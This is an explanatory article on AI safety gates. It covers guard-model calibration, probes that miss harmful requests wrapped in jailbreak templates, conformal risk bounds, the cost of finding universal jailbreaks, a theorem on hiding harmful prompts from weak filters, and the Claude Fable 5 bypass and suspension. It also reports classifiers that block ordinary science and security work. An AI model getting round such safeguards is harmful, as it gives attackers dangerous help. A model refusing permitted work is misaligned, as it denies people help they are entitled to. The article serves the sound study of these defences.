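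LLaDA-Guard, a guard model that Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety Reconstructed*, shows where the correction belongs. It hides parts of the text it is judging and measures how well it can reconstruct them under each label:

score = log p( text | unsafe ) − log p( text | safe )

Lek and colleagues trained it on 20,000 unsafe and 20,000 safe examples and treat any score above zero as unsafe, which assumes that both labels are equally likely beforehand. At a base rate of one unsafe case in 10,000, the score would have to exceed 9.2 for "unsafe" to be the more likely label. They acknowledge that an operator often doesn't know the real rate. If harm is ten times as common as the operator believes, the true probability of harm is about ten times as high as a low score corrected for the assumed rate would indicate.

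### How well guard models are calibrated

Lek and colleagues compared the calibration of 13 guard models on seven public datasets. The table gives averages for six of the guards. The AUPRC column leaves out one dataset that contains only harmless prompts.

| Guard model | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 13.8% | 0.113 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 10.9% | 0.104 |
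| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 8.8% | 0.085 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 9.5% | 0.098 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 12.7% | 0.127 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.814 | 25.8% | 0.207 |

Qwen3Guard ranks cases best, but Llama Guard 3 is better calibrated despite ranking them much less well. LLaDA-Guard was the best calibrated in a test by its own developers. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Qwen3Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 3.2% on one set of responses and 26.9% on OpenAI's moderation data. Differences in labelling policy, which also affect F1 scores, probably explain some of this variation.

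An earlier study, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), tested nine guards on 12 datasets and found larger errors. When the guards classified prompts, their average expected calibration error ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

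Jailbreak prompts made calibration worse. On a set of them, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. These figures suggest that WildGuard was underconfident on many of the prompts, although Liu and colleagues describe guard models as generally overconfident. An F1 of 92.8% means that WildGuard was wrong on at most about 13% of the prompts, so overconfidence can account for at most about 13 of the 34.9 points. If both figures come from the same verdicts, the rest must be underconfidence. WildGuard apparently classified many jailbreaks correctly but gave them modest scores. An operator who raised the threshold to 0.99 to limit false alarms could miss attacks that WildGuard catches at 0.5.

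A guard's calibration also depends on which model is answering. Liu and colleagues had the guards judge ten models' responses to jailbreaks. WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.2% for responses from Qwen and 37.3% for those from Koala, and Llama Guard 2's ranged from 5.8% to 39.4%. An operator who changes the answering model should recheck the guard's calibration.

Simple corrections did little to improve the guards' calibration on prompts. Liu and colleagues chose a temperature for each guard on one dataset and applied it to the others. WildGuard's average ECE fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%. The datasets differ in policy and in their share of harmful prompts, and a temperature can't correct for either. They also tried *contextual calibration*, which measures a guard's bias towards one label on a blank input and adjusts its scores to compensate.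 This reduced Llama Guard 3's ECE to 15.4% but raised WildGuard's to 24.1%.

Another problem is that a score read as the chance of an unsafe response may partly measure the prompt. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 blank responses to classify, its average probability that the response was safe was 63% after a safe prompt and 16% after an unsafe one. When Lek and colleagues paired the same safe responses with unsafe prompts instead of safe ones, the share that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points.

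### What probes can learn instead of harm

A probe can be almost perfect on data like its training data but fail on other data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts using the hidden states of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, the probes were right at least 98% of the time. On two new sets of harmful prompts, HarmBench and AdvBench, they caught between 0% and 43%. Using larger models didn't help, and one probe on Gemma 3 27B missed every prompt in HarmBench.

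Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned how harmful prompts are phrased, and ran several tests. The first used a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases and can't represent a request's consequences. It was right 84% to 100% of the time on the original datasets, and usually over 95%, so a high score on them doesn't require any understanding of harm.

They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the innocent prompts so that they no longer followed the pattern of the harmful ones, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Both sets were harmless, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms.

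The probes also reacted to vocabulary, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The models themselves could recognise harm, and three of them were right at least 96.5% of the time on four datasets when asked directly whether prompts were safe.

Wang and colleagues' tests are good evidence that the probes they trained learned superficial patterns, but they don't establish the paper's broader conclusion that this is inherent to probing. For the transfer tests, they trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, with at most 500 prompts from each. The harmless prompts were instructions, while the harmful datasets consist largely of questions, so a probe could score well just by telling questions from instructions.

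*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) used SafeSwitch's training data and got very different results on the same two benchmarks. Its probes caught over 99% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and at least 96% in HarmBench. Probes can therefore transfer to new harmful requests, although these still raised many false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

### Evidence that disappears before the last token

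Doda's probes failed in another way. They read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, as SafeSwitch's probes can. Doda took harmful requests absent from the probes' training data and put each one inside standard jailbreak templates, which surround it with role-play or other instructions.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
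| Same requests in templates caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| False alarms on harmless prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Giving the probe more capacity didn't reliably help. Widening it from 64 to 1,024 raised detection by about six points on Llama but lowered it by eight on OLMo.

Doda then ran the same probes at every token of the prompts they had missed. Automatic matching could locate the original harmful request in 279 of these prompts. In all 279, the probe gave a high score at the request, but the score had dropped by the last token. The hidden states did contain the evidence, but the gate missed it because it used the score at the last token.

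Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt doesn't solve this. It flagged every jailbreak but also every one of the harmless prompts. Doda had more success with a model of how the hidden states change from token to token. It compares how well two patterns, one learned from harmful prompts and one from harmless ones, explain the whole sequence z:

score = (1/T) · [ log p_harmful(z) − log p_harmless(z) ]

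where T is the number of tokens. Trained only on plain prompts, it caught 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the original probes had missed and reduced false alarms to between 6% and 15%.

Doda presents this as a way to diagnose the failure, and it would need more testing before anyone used it as a gate. The false alarms come from harmless prompts without templates, so the model may have learned to flag long, unusual prompts regardless of what they ask for. Placing harmless requests inside the same templates would test this.

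### Limiting risk without calibrated scores

*Conformal risk control* sets a threshold that limits the average rate of bad outcomes, even if the scores are badly calibrated. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved this guarantee in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). *CORA* (2026) applies the method to agents that operate phone apps, letting them execute an action only if its estimated risk is low enough.

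For a gate, the operator collects n past requests, lets the model answer all of them and labels the outputs. The operator also chooses a limit α. Let L_i(τ) be 1 if output i was bad and its score was at or below τ, meaning that the gate would have let it through, and 0 otherwise. The operator then chooses

τ̂ = the largest τ for which [ Σ_i L_i(τ) + 1 ] / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 counts the next request as a failure. With 999 labelled requests and α = 1%, the operator can choose the highest threshold that would have let through at most nine bad outputs. With fewer than 99 labelled requests, the gate would have to block everything, even if there were no failures among them.

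The guarantee is

E[ L_{n+1}(τ̂) ] ≤ α

The method requires that the loss never fall as the gate becomes more permissive and that the data be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival for the labelled requests and the next one is equally likely. The next request is then no more likely to be a failure than any of the labelled ones, which is why a count of past failures can be used to limit future ones. This assumption can fail under the same changes that void Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, or when users react to the gate.

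The guarantee applies to the average over both future requests and possible samples of labelled data. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of tumour pixels that an image model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits went over the limit. An operator who wants assurance about one particular threshold needs a high-probability bound like Geifman and El-Yaniv's.

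*CORA* takes α = 1% to mean that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. This claim is slightly too strong, because the formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the gate blocks. If the gate executes only half of them, up to 2% of the executed actions could be harmful without breaking the guarantee.

Choosing α is harder when harm is rare. If one request in 10,000 would lead to harm, a gate that lets everything through already satisfies α = 1%. Preventing 95% of the harm would require an α of five in a million, and therefore at least 199,999 labelled requests. A more practical approach is to apply the method only to harmful requests and limit the share that the gate misses. This takes far fewer labels, but the harmful examples have to resemble later attacks.

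Since the guarantee holds for any score, an operator may not need to recalibrate the scores first. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) recalibrated the scores of a gate that routes requests between models. This reduced the ECE from 0.18 to 0.06 but changed the share of requests routed by at most 2.5 percentage points. How well the scores ranked requests mattered more. Calibration is still necessary when an error is more serious for some requests than for others, or when a gate combines probabilities, as SafeSwitch does.

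### What small samples allow

Some gates give no score. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) studied general-purpose models that follow written instructions to block or allow a text. Many hosted models don't reveal their probabilities, so there is no threshold to adjust. Jawad and colleagues instead tried different instructions and kept those for which they could show that the rate of missed attacks was below a limit.

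Every set of instructions that passed also stayed within the limit on new test data. But the limits were 10%, 20% and 30%, far looser than a gate against weapons would need. With GPT-5.4 mini and the 10% limit, the best instructions missed 1% of attacks in one test but blocked 22% of harmless texts. Jawad and colleagues warn that the guarantee can fail if the mix of attacks, the users or the judging model changes, and that it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

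Their bound comes from the equation Geifman and El-Yaniv used. At 95% confidence, no failures in n cases give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. A gate that catches all 1,000 harmful requests in a test could still miss up to about 0.3% of harmful requests in use. A single miss in the test raises that limit to 0.47%. If the test has only 100 harmful requests and the gate catches them all, the limit is about 3%.

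Harmless requests are easy to collect, and about 6,000 without a false alarm are enough to show a false positive rate below 0.05%. To show that a gate misses fewer than one harmful request in 1,000, developers need about 3,000 harmful requests, and the gate must catch them all. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, an operator would have to search about 30 million requests to find that many. Developers therefore use synthetic or commissioned attacks, which may not resemble real ones.

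### What operators would have to publish

Public test sets can't show whether a gate's scores are accurate for the requests it receives. A refusal rate, such as the 0.05% that Anthropic measured for its final system, includes both right and wrong flags. Operators would have to publish, for each range of scores, how many requests fell into it, how many of them a person checked, and how many turned out to be harmful or to produce a wrong answer.

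The operator would also have to check requests that the gate didn't flag, and a simple random sample works poorly for this when harm is rare. In the earlier example, a gate that catches 95 of 100 harmful requests leaves five among almost a million unflagged ones. A random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of them. The operator could then conclude only that fewer than 0.03% of unflagged requests are harmful. That limit is 300 per million, three times the total number of harmful requests in the example. It is better to check more of the unflagged requests with higher scores, then weight the results by the number of requests in each score range.

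The figures should come with the labelling policy and a measure of how often reviewers disagree, because both affect the apparent calibration. *SITO* (2026) calculates precision cautiously, at several assumed base rates, using the lower confidence limit for recall and the upper one for the false positive rate. This way, a small test without false alarms doesn't produce a claim of perfect precision. Liu and colleagues want developers to report calibration whenever they release a guard model. Operators would also have to repeat the measurement for each answering model and after each major update, and report jailbreaks separately from ordinary requests.

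## Whether gates hold against people trying to pass them

Methods such as conformal risk control rely on future requests resembling the ones an operator has tested. A gate that misses 1% of the harmful requests in a test should miss about 1% of similar requests in use, but an attacker can search for prompts the gate misses and send only those. The attacker can also try again after each refusal, whereas a test usually counts each request once.

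If every attempt had the same independent chance q of getting through, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 1% and n = 100, this is 63%.

Real misses aren't independent. A gate that always gives the same text the same score will refuse the hundredth copy of a prompt if it refused the first. Misses also tend to share a cause, so a method that hides the purpose of one harmful request may work for many others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares such a method to a reusable key. The table compares two hypothetical gates that both miss 1% of attacks. At gate A, each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through. At gate B, one method in a hundred works on every request, and the rest never work.

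| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in a test | 1% | 1% |
| At least one success in 100 tries with one random method | 63% | 1% |
| At least one success in 100 tries, each with a new random method | 63% | 63% |
| Ten further requests all succeed with a method that has worked once | 1 in 10^20 | Certain |

Gates A and B have the same miss rate, but someone who needs reliable answers to many questions has almost no chance of getting them through gate A and needs only one good method to get them through gate B. Testers therefore also measure how much time or money it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

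### How much effort an attack takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The technology news site UKTN (2025) reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, but that every system the institute tested remained vulnerable.

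In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's red team, which simulates attacks, had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is long enough to discourage a casual user, but not a determined group with the right skills.

The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the company and the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the institute's red-team lead put it at about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and five hours for others. Companies concentrate their defences on a few kinds of misuse, and other requests can take only about ten minutes. A single time for a model can therefore be misleading unless the tester also names the kind of request.

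FAR.AI measured the cost, rather than the time, of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a method that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemistry or hacking. It built a toolkit that automatically combines known kinds of attack, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every field tested, and $24 was enough for hacking alone. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

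These estimates assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, so the two stronger models may be easier to defeat than its result suggests. FAR.AI and the institute tested each model with all its safeguards, including its training to refuse, so their figures don't show how much of the protection comes from a gate.

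Testers have also found fewer jailbreaks in successive models from one company. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the security group 0DIN found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. All 11 were known before Fable 5's release. The testers lost access to Fable 5 before they finished, so 11 is a minimum, and these counts don't measure how much harm each jailbreak makes possible.

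### What theory rules out

Better engineering has made attacks harder, but there may be a limit to what a gate can detect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove that some models can't be protected by a much weaker gate. A revised version was published as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026).

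Their main theorem starts with any source G of innocent prompts, as long as the prompts are varied enough. It shows that there is a second source, G′, and a model that gives harmful responses to prompts from G′. No gate F that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart, so

P( F flags a prompt from G′ ) ≈ P( F flags a prompt from G )

Such a gate can't solve the problem by flagging more requests, because even when it flags 44% of the harmless prompts, it catches only about 44% of the dangerous ones.

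The proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The best-known version takes a number n, the product of two secret primes p and q, and asks for

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, a solver has to square r, keep the remainder, and repeat this t times. The creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut:

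e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

solution = r^e mod n

With p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings give the solution 16. The shortcut reduces the exponent from 1,024 to 24 and also gives 16. When the primes are very large and t is in the billions, the shortcut saves almost all the computation.

In the proof, solving a time-lock puzzle unlocks a harmful instruction. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle, but the gate doesn't, and without the solution the gate can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. The 2026 version also relies on *one-way functions*, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Cryptographers widely accept both assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

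Ball and colleagues also prove stronger results for models that cooperate with an attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, no gate running in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical algorithm, can detect the dangerous prompts, even if the gate is more powerful than the model. The same holds if the model publishes a key for encrypting messages to it.

Waiting for the response doesn't always solve the problem. A further theorem shows that a model can be constructed whose harmful responses look the same as harmless ones to any efficient gate, even one that runs for longer than the model. But the harm in this theorem is unusual because it only becomes apparent after far more computation than the gate can do. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that checking responses is easy when the harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is more relevant to something like a complex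 business plan with harmful consequences than to plain instructions for making a weapon.

The main objection to applying these results in practice is that they concern models built for the proof. The theorem shows that no weak gate works for every possible model, so one might still work for Claude or GPT. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Their example is the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in an attack on Ethereum. This is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it doesn't show how often real models have such a weakness.

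"Significantly faster" also has a technical meaning. If solving the puzzle takes t steps, the theorem typically covers gates limited to t^ε steps, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5 and a trillion steps for the model, the gate would have only a million. The theorem doesn't automatically cover a gate that uses a tenth or a hundredth of the model's compute. Ball and colleagues conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, but their proof doesn't establish that every model needs an equally powerful gate.

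The results also don't rule out gates that use the model's internals. Ball and colleagues consider gates that can send prompts to the model during training but can't inspect its weights, and they argue that government auditors should have access to those weights. A probe has some of this access, but one that runs only at the end of the prompt may be too early to detect a hidden instruction that the model works out while it reasons. A probe that runs throughout the response would have a better chance of detecting it.

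### Making attacks expensive

Developers don't need a perfect gate to discourage attackers. Suppose each attempt costs a and has an independent chance q of revealing a working method. If an attempt leads to a ban with probability b, and a replacement account costs K, then

expected cost of finding a method = (a + bK) / q

Suppose each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of passing the gate, so an attacker needs 10,000 attempts on average. If refused requests are free and nobody closes the account, the search costs almost nothing. A charge of $0.02 per attempt raises the expected cost to $200. If 1% of attempts also lead to a ban and a new account costs $50, the expected cost rises to $5,200. In this invented example, closing accounts adds $5,000 to the attacker's expected cost, while charging for requests adds only $200.

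To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before Claude has written anything. The charge applies to refusals by its classifiers for biology, for building advanced language models and for *distillation*, which here means extracting Claude's internal reasoning. Anthropic chose these categories because they had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Hacking requests refused before any output remain free, presumably because Anthropic would otherwise charge many legitimate users for its own mistakes.

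Monitoring an account provides evidence that a single prompt can't. A person who sends 300 variations of a refused request leaves an obvious pattern, even if the last one looks harmless. Anthropic's nightly review of flagged conversations groups them by customer for this reason. The company also uses signs that an account is trustworthy to reduce needless refusals. Attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts, but then they have to pay for those accounts and hide the links between them.

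A further defence is to add layers. Anthropic combines its classifiers with access controls, training the model to refuse, and monitoring after the event. The benefit depends on whether the layers make the same mistakes. If two gates miss shares m₁ and m₂ of attacks and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ · √[ m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂) ]

Two gates that each miss 1% will together miss 0.01% if the correlation ρ between their misses is 0, but about 0.5% if ρ is 0.5. A second classifier trained on similar data may therefore add little protection, while a gate that uses different evidence can add a lot.

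In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues tested this idea with ReFuse, a detector for *diffusion language models*. These models start with a response of blank positions and fill them in over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. They therefore have hidden states for the response before they have chosen any of its words. The researchers trained one linear classifier on the hidden states of the prompt and another on those of the blank response, then combined their scores. Each classifier caught attacks that the other missed.

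| Defence | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No added detector | 63.29% |
| Prompt classifier | 11.27% |
| ReFuse (both classifiers) | 3.31% |

The second classifier thus stopped about 70% of the remaining successful attacks, and ReFuse refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests on standard tests. The results also suggest that a gate can use more than the prompt's hidden states before any text is generated. But Hazimeh and colleagues tested only one model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, and most commercial chatbots write from left to right, so they have no such states. Some of the attacks were designed for diffusion models, but an attacker who knew about ReFuse could search for prompts that mislead both classifiers.

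Raising the cost of attacking one model may also lead attackers to switch to another. FAR.AI argues that overall security depends on the least secure advanced model people can access. If it costs $58 to attack Grok 4.5 and $14,000 to attack Fable 5, an attacker has little reason to choose Fable 5 unless it offers help that Grok can't. Strong gates therefore matter most on the models with the most dangerous abilities.

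### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported bypass led the US government to restrict access to a commercial model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

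On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its models. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) criticizes the order for giving no details of the security concern. It also says the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak.

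Anthropic and the government worked on the problem for the next two weeks. On June 26, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter dated June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

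Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a retrained classifier. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles new ones. Someone who repeated the technique many times could still get some responses through, though Anthropic expects those responses to lack the detail an attacker would need.

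Anthropic considers the original bypass minor. It tested less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and reports that they found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic thinks the technique only bypassed the block on requests in Fable 5's safety margin, which are probably harmless.

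The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This suggests that the government's evaluators didn't see the bypass as a sign of generally weak safeguards, but the account comes from Anthropic, whose product they were evaluating.

Outside experts also criticised the order. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read a copy of the research that Anthropic gave her. According to her description in CyberScoop, researchers asked three Claude models to review open-source code with known flaws, and Fable 5 at first refused. Other experts told CyberScoop that the research didn't show anyone gaining access to the dangerous new abilities that worried officials. Moussouris and others signed an open letter asking the Commerce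 Secretary to lift the controls, and Techzine reports that more than a hundred experts have called for this.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Techzine reports that Moussouris believes no jailbreak took place. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Both views fit the evidence that the gate failed to block something it was meant to block, and that the result gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. The government's concern would be stronger if the same technique worked for more dangerous tasks, but Anthropic reports that the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities.

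To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities gets level 0, whatever its other scores.

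Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would be rated level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon finding would probably also be rated at or near 0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. This rating is a sensible measure of immediate danger but a poor measure of a gate's quality, because a jailbreak's severity can fall just because rival models have improved, even if the gate is still as weak as before.

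The new classifier didn't satisfy the critics who wanted defenders to have more access. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris objected to "trigger-happy guardrails" that block defenders and waste computing power. She argues that vulnerabilities remain in software whether or not a model is allowed to point them out, so a gate that stops defenders from finding them gives attackers more time.

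## What happens to a flagged request and what false alarms cost

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the gate does with flagged requests. A defender whose request goes to a weaker model loses less than one who gets no answer. This harm determines how many false alarms are worth accepting. Verified access can prevent false alarms entirely for approved people.

### Why a cheaper response justifies a lower threshold

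Under Chow's rule, a gate should refuse a request when the probability p of a harmful answer exceeds c/L. Suppose a harmful answer costs L = 1,000 and a refusal costs c = 10, so the threshold is 1%. Now give the gate the option of sending the request to a weaker model. This costs f = 1, and the weaker model would still do a fraction r = 0.2 of the harm. Then

expected cost of answering = pL

expected cost of fallback = f + prL

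cost of refusing = c

Fallback is cheaper than answering when

p > f / [ (1 − r) · L ] = 1/800 = 0.125%

and refusing is cheaper than fallback when

p > (c − f) / (r · L) = 9/200 = 4.5%

| Chance of a harmful answer | Cost of answering | Cost of fallback | Cost of refusing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 10 | Answer |
| 0.5% | 5 | 2 | 10 | Fall back |
| 10% | 100 | 21 | 10 | Refuse |

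If the gate can fall back to another model, it should start intervening at one eighth of the old threshold. In the middle row, it should switch models even though the strong model's answer would be harmless 199 times in 200.

This result depends on the switch to the weaker model doing little harm to the user. If the harm to a researcher is 8 instead of 1, all three choices are equally bad at p = 1%, and fallback is never better than both of the others. An operator who assumes that users barely notice the weaker model will set the threshold too low for those who need the stronger one.

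Verified access changes p, the probability of misuse, rather than the loss from a flag. If 0.5% of everyone who sends a certain request would misuse the answer, the gate should fall back. If only 0.01% of verified senders would, the expected loss is 0.1 from answering and about 1 from falling back, so verified senders should get the strong model.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic chose fallback for Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. In its launch announcement, Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal from Fable.

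The biology gate sent almost all biology requests to Opus 4.8. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but Anthropic no longer trusted that boundary because it was worried about well-resourced groups and about how much real laboratory work the new model could support. In one test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Anthropic's new models beat specialised protein models without any training for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic later said the alternative to such a broad gate was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

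Much of what the gate blocked was in the *safety margin*, the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution. The margin catches dangerous requests that look slightly safer than they are and gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets just past the boundary reaches harmless material first. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

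For cybersecurity, Anthropic published the policy behind the gate in July.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
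| Benign | Debugging, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |

The high-risk category covers everyday work for security professionals. Anthropic blocked it because whether a request is for an attack or an authorised test depends on who is asking, and the gate couldn't check that.

The company reported that fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions on average. A typical user would rarely encounter it, but a biologist might encounter it often. If 4% of all sessions were about biology, the gate could send every one of them to the weaker model and the overall rate could still be under 5%.

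One false alarm early in a long task can leave the user with the weaker model for the rest of the task. Once a request has triggered fallback, later turns in the conversation can go straight to that model, as Bricken and colleagues explain to developers. Sending the same request to Fable again doesn't help, because the flagged text is still in the conversation.

### What testers measured

Independent testers encountered the gate as soon as they tried to score Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results. Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work, scored Fable 5 twice, first with Opus 4.8 answering the requests Fable 5 refused and then with every refusal counted as a failure.

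| Test | With fallback | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Overall Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |

On GPQA Diamond, the change moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. If both scores come from the same answers, the 37.6-point gap consists of questions that the gate blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the gate blocked more than a third of an ordinary science test. The overall index barely moved, so an average can easily hide a gate that makes a model almost useless in one field.

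The lower score also reflects what some customers received. Fallback was automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but developers using Fable 5 through the API got a refusal for a flagged request unless they had turned fallback on. They had to turn it on for every request, so a "retry" button whose code left out the setting would still produce refusals.

GPQA Diamond shows how much better fallback is than refusal, but not how much worse it is than an answer from Fable 5, because nobody knows how Fable 5 would have done on the blocked questions. Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents, gives a rough idea. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself, it passed 22.8%, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The gate intervened in about 35% of the tasks. If Fable 5 would have had a similar advantage on those tasks, fallback led to about seven fewer successes for every 100 tasks it affected.

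The cleanest comparison is between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. They are the same model, but Mythos has fewer restrictions. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable scores 55.8% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Mythos scores 60.9%. Fable's extra safeguards thus lowered its score by 5.1 points on this test, even though weaker models completed the blocked tasks.

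The gate also had a downside for people whose requests never triggered it. Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and responses for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false alarms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with secret questions, declined to run its verified evaluation on those terms. Anthropic has since developed a system that keeps the data in storage the customer controls.

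### Fewer fallbacks in August and September

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, and help doctors with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

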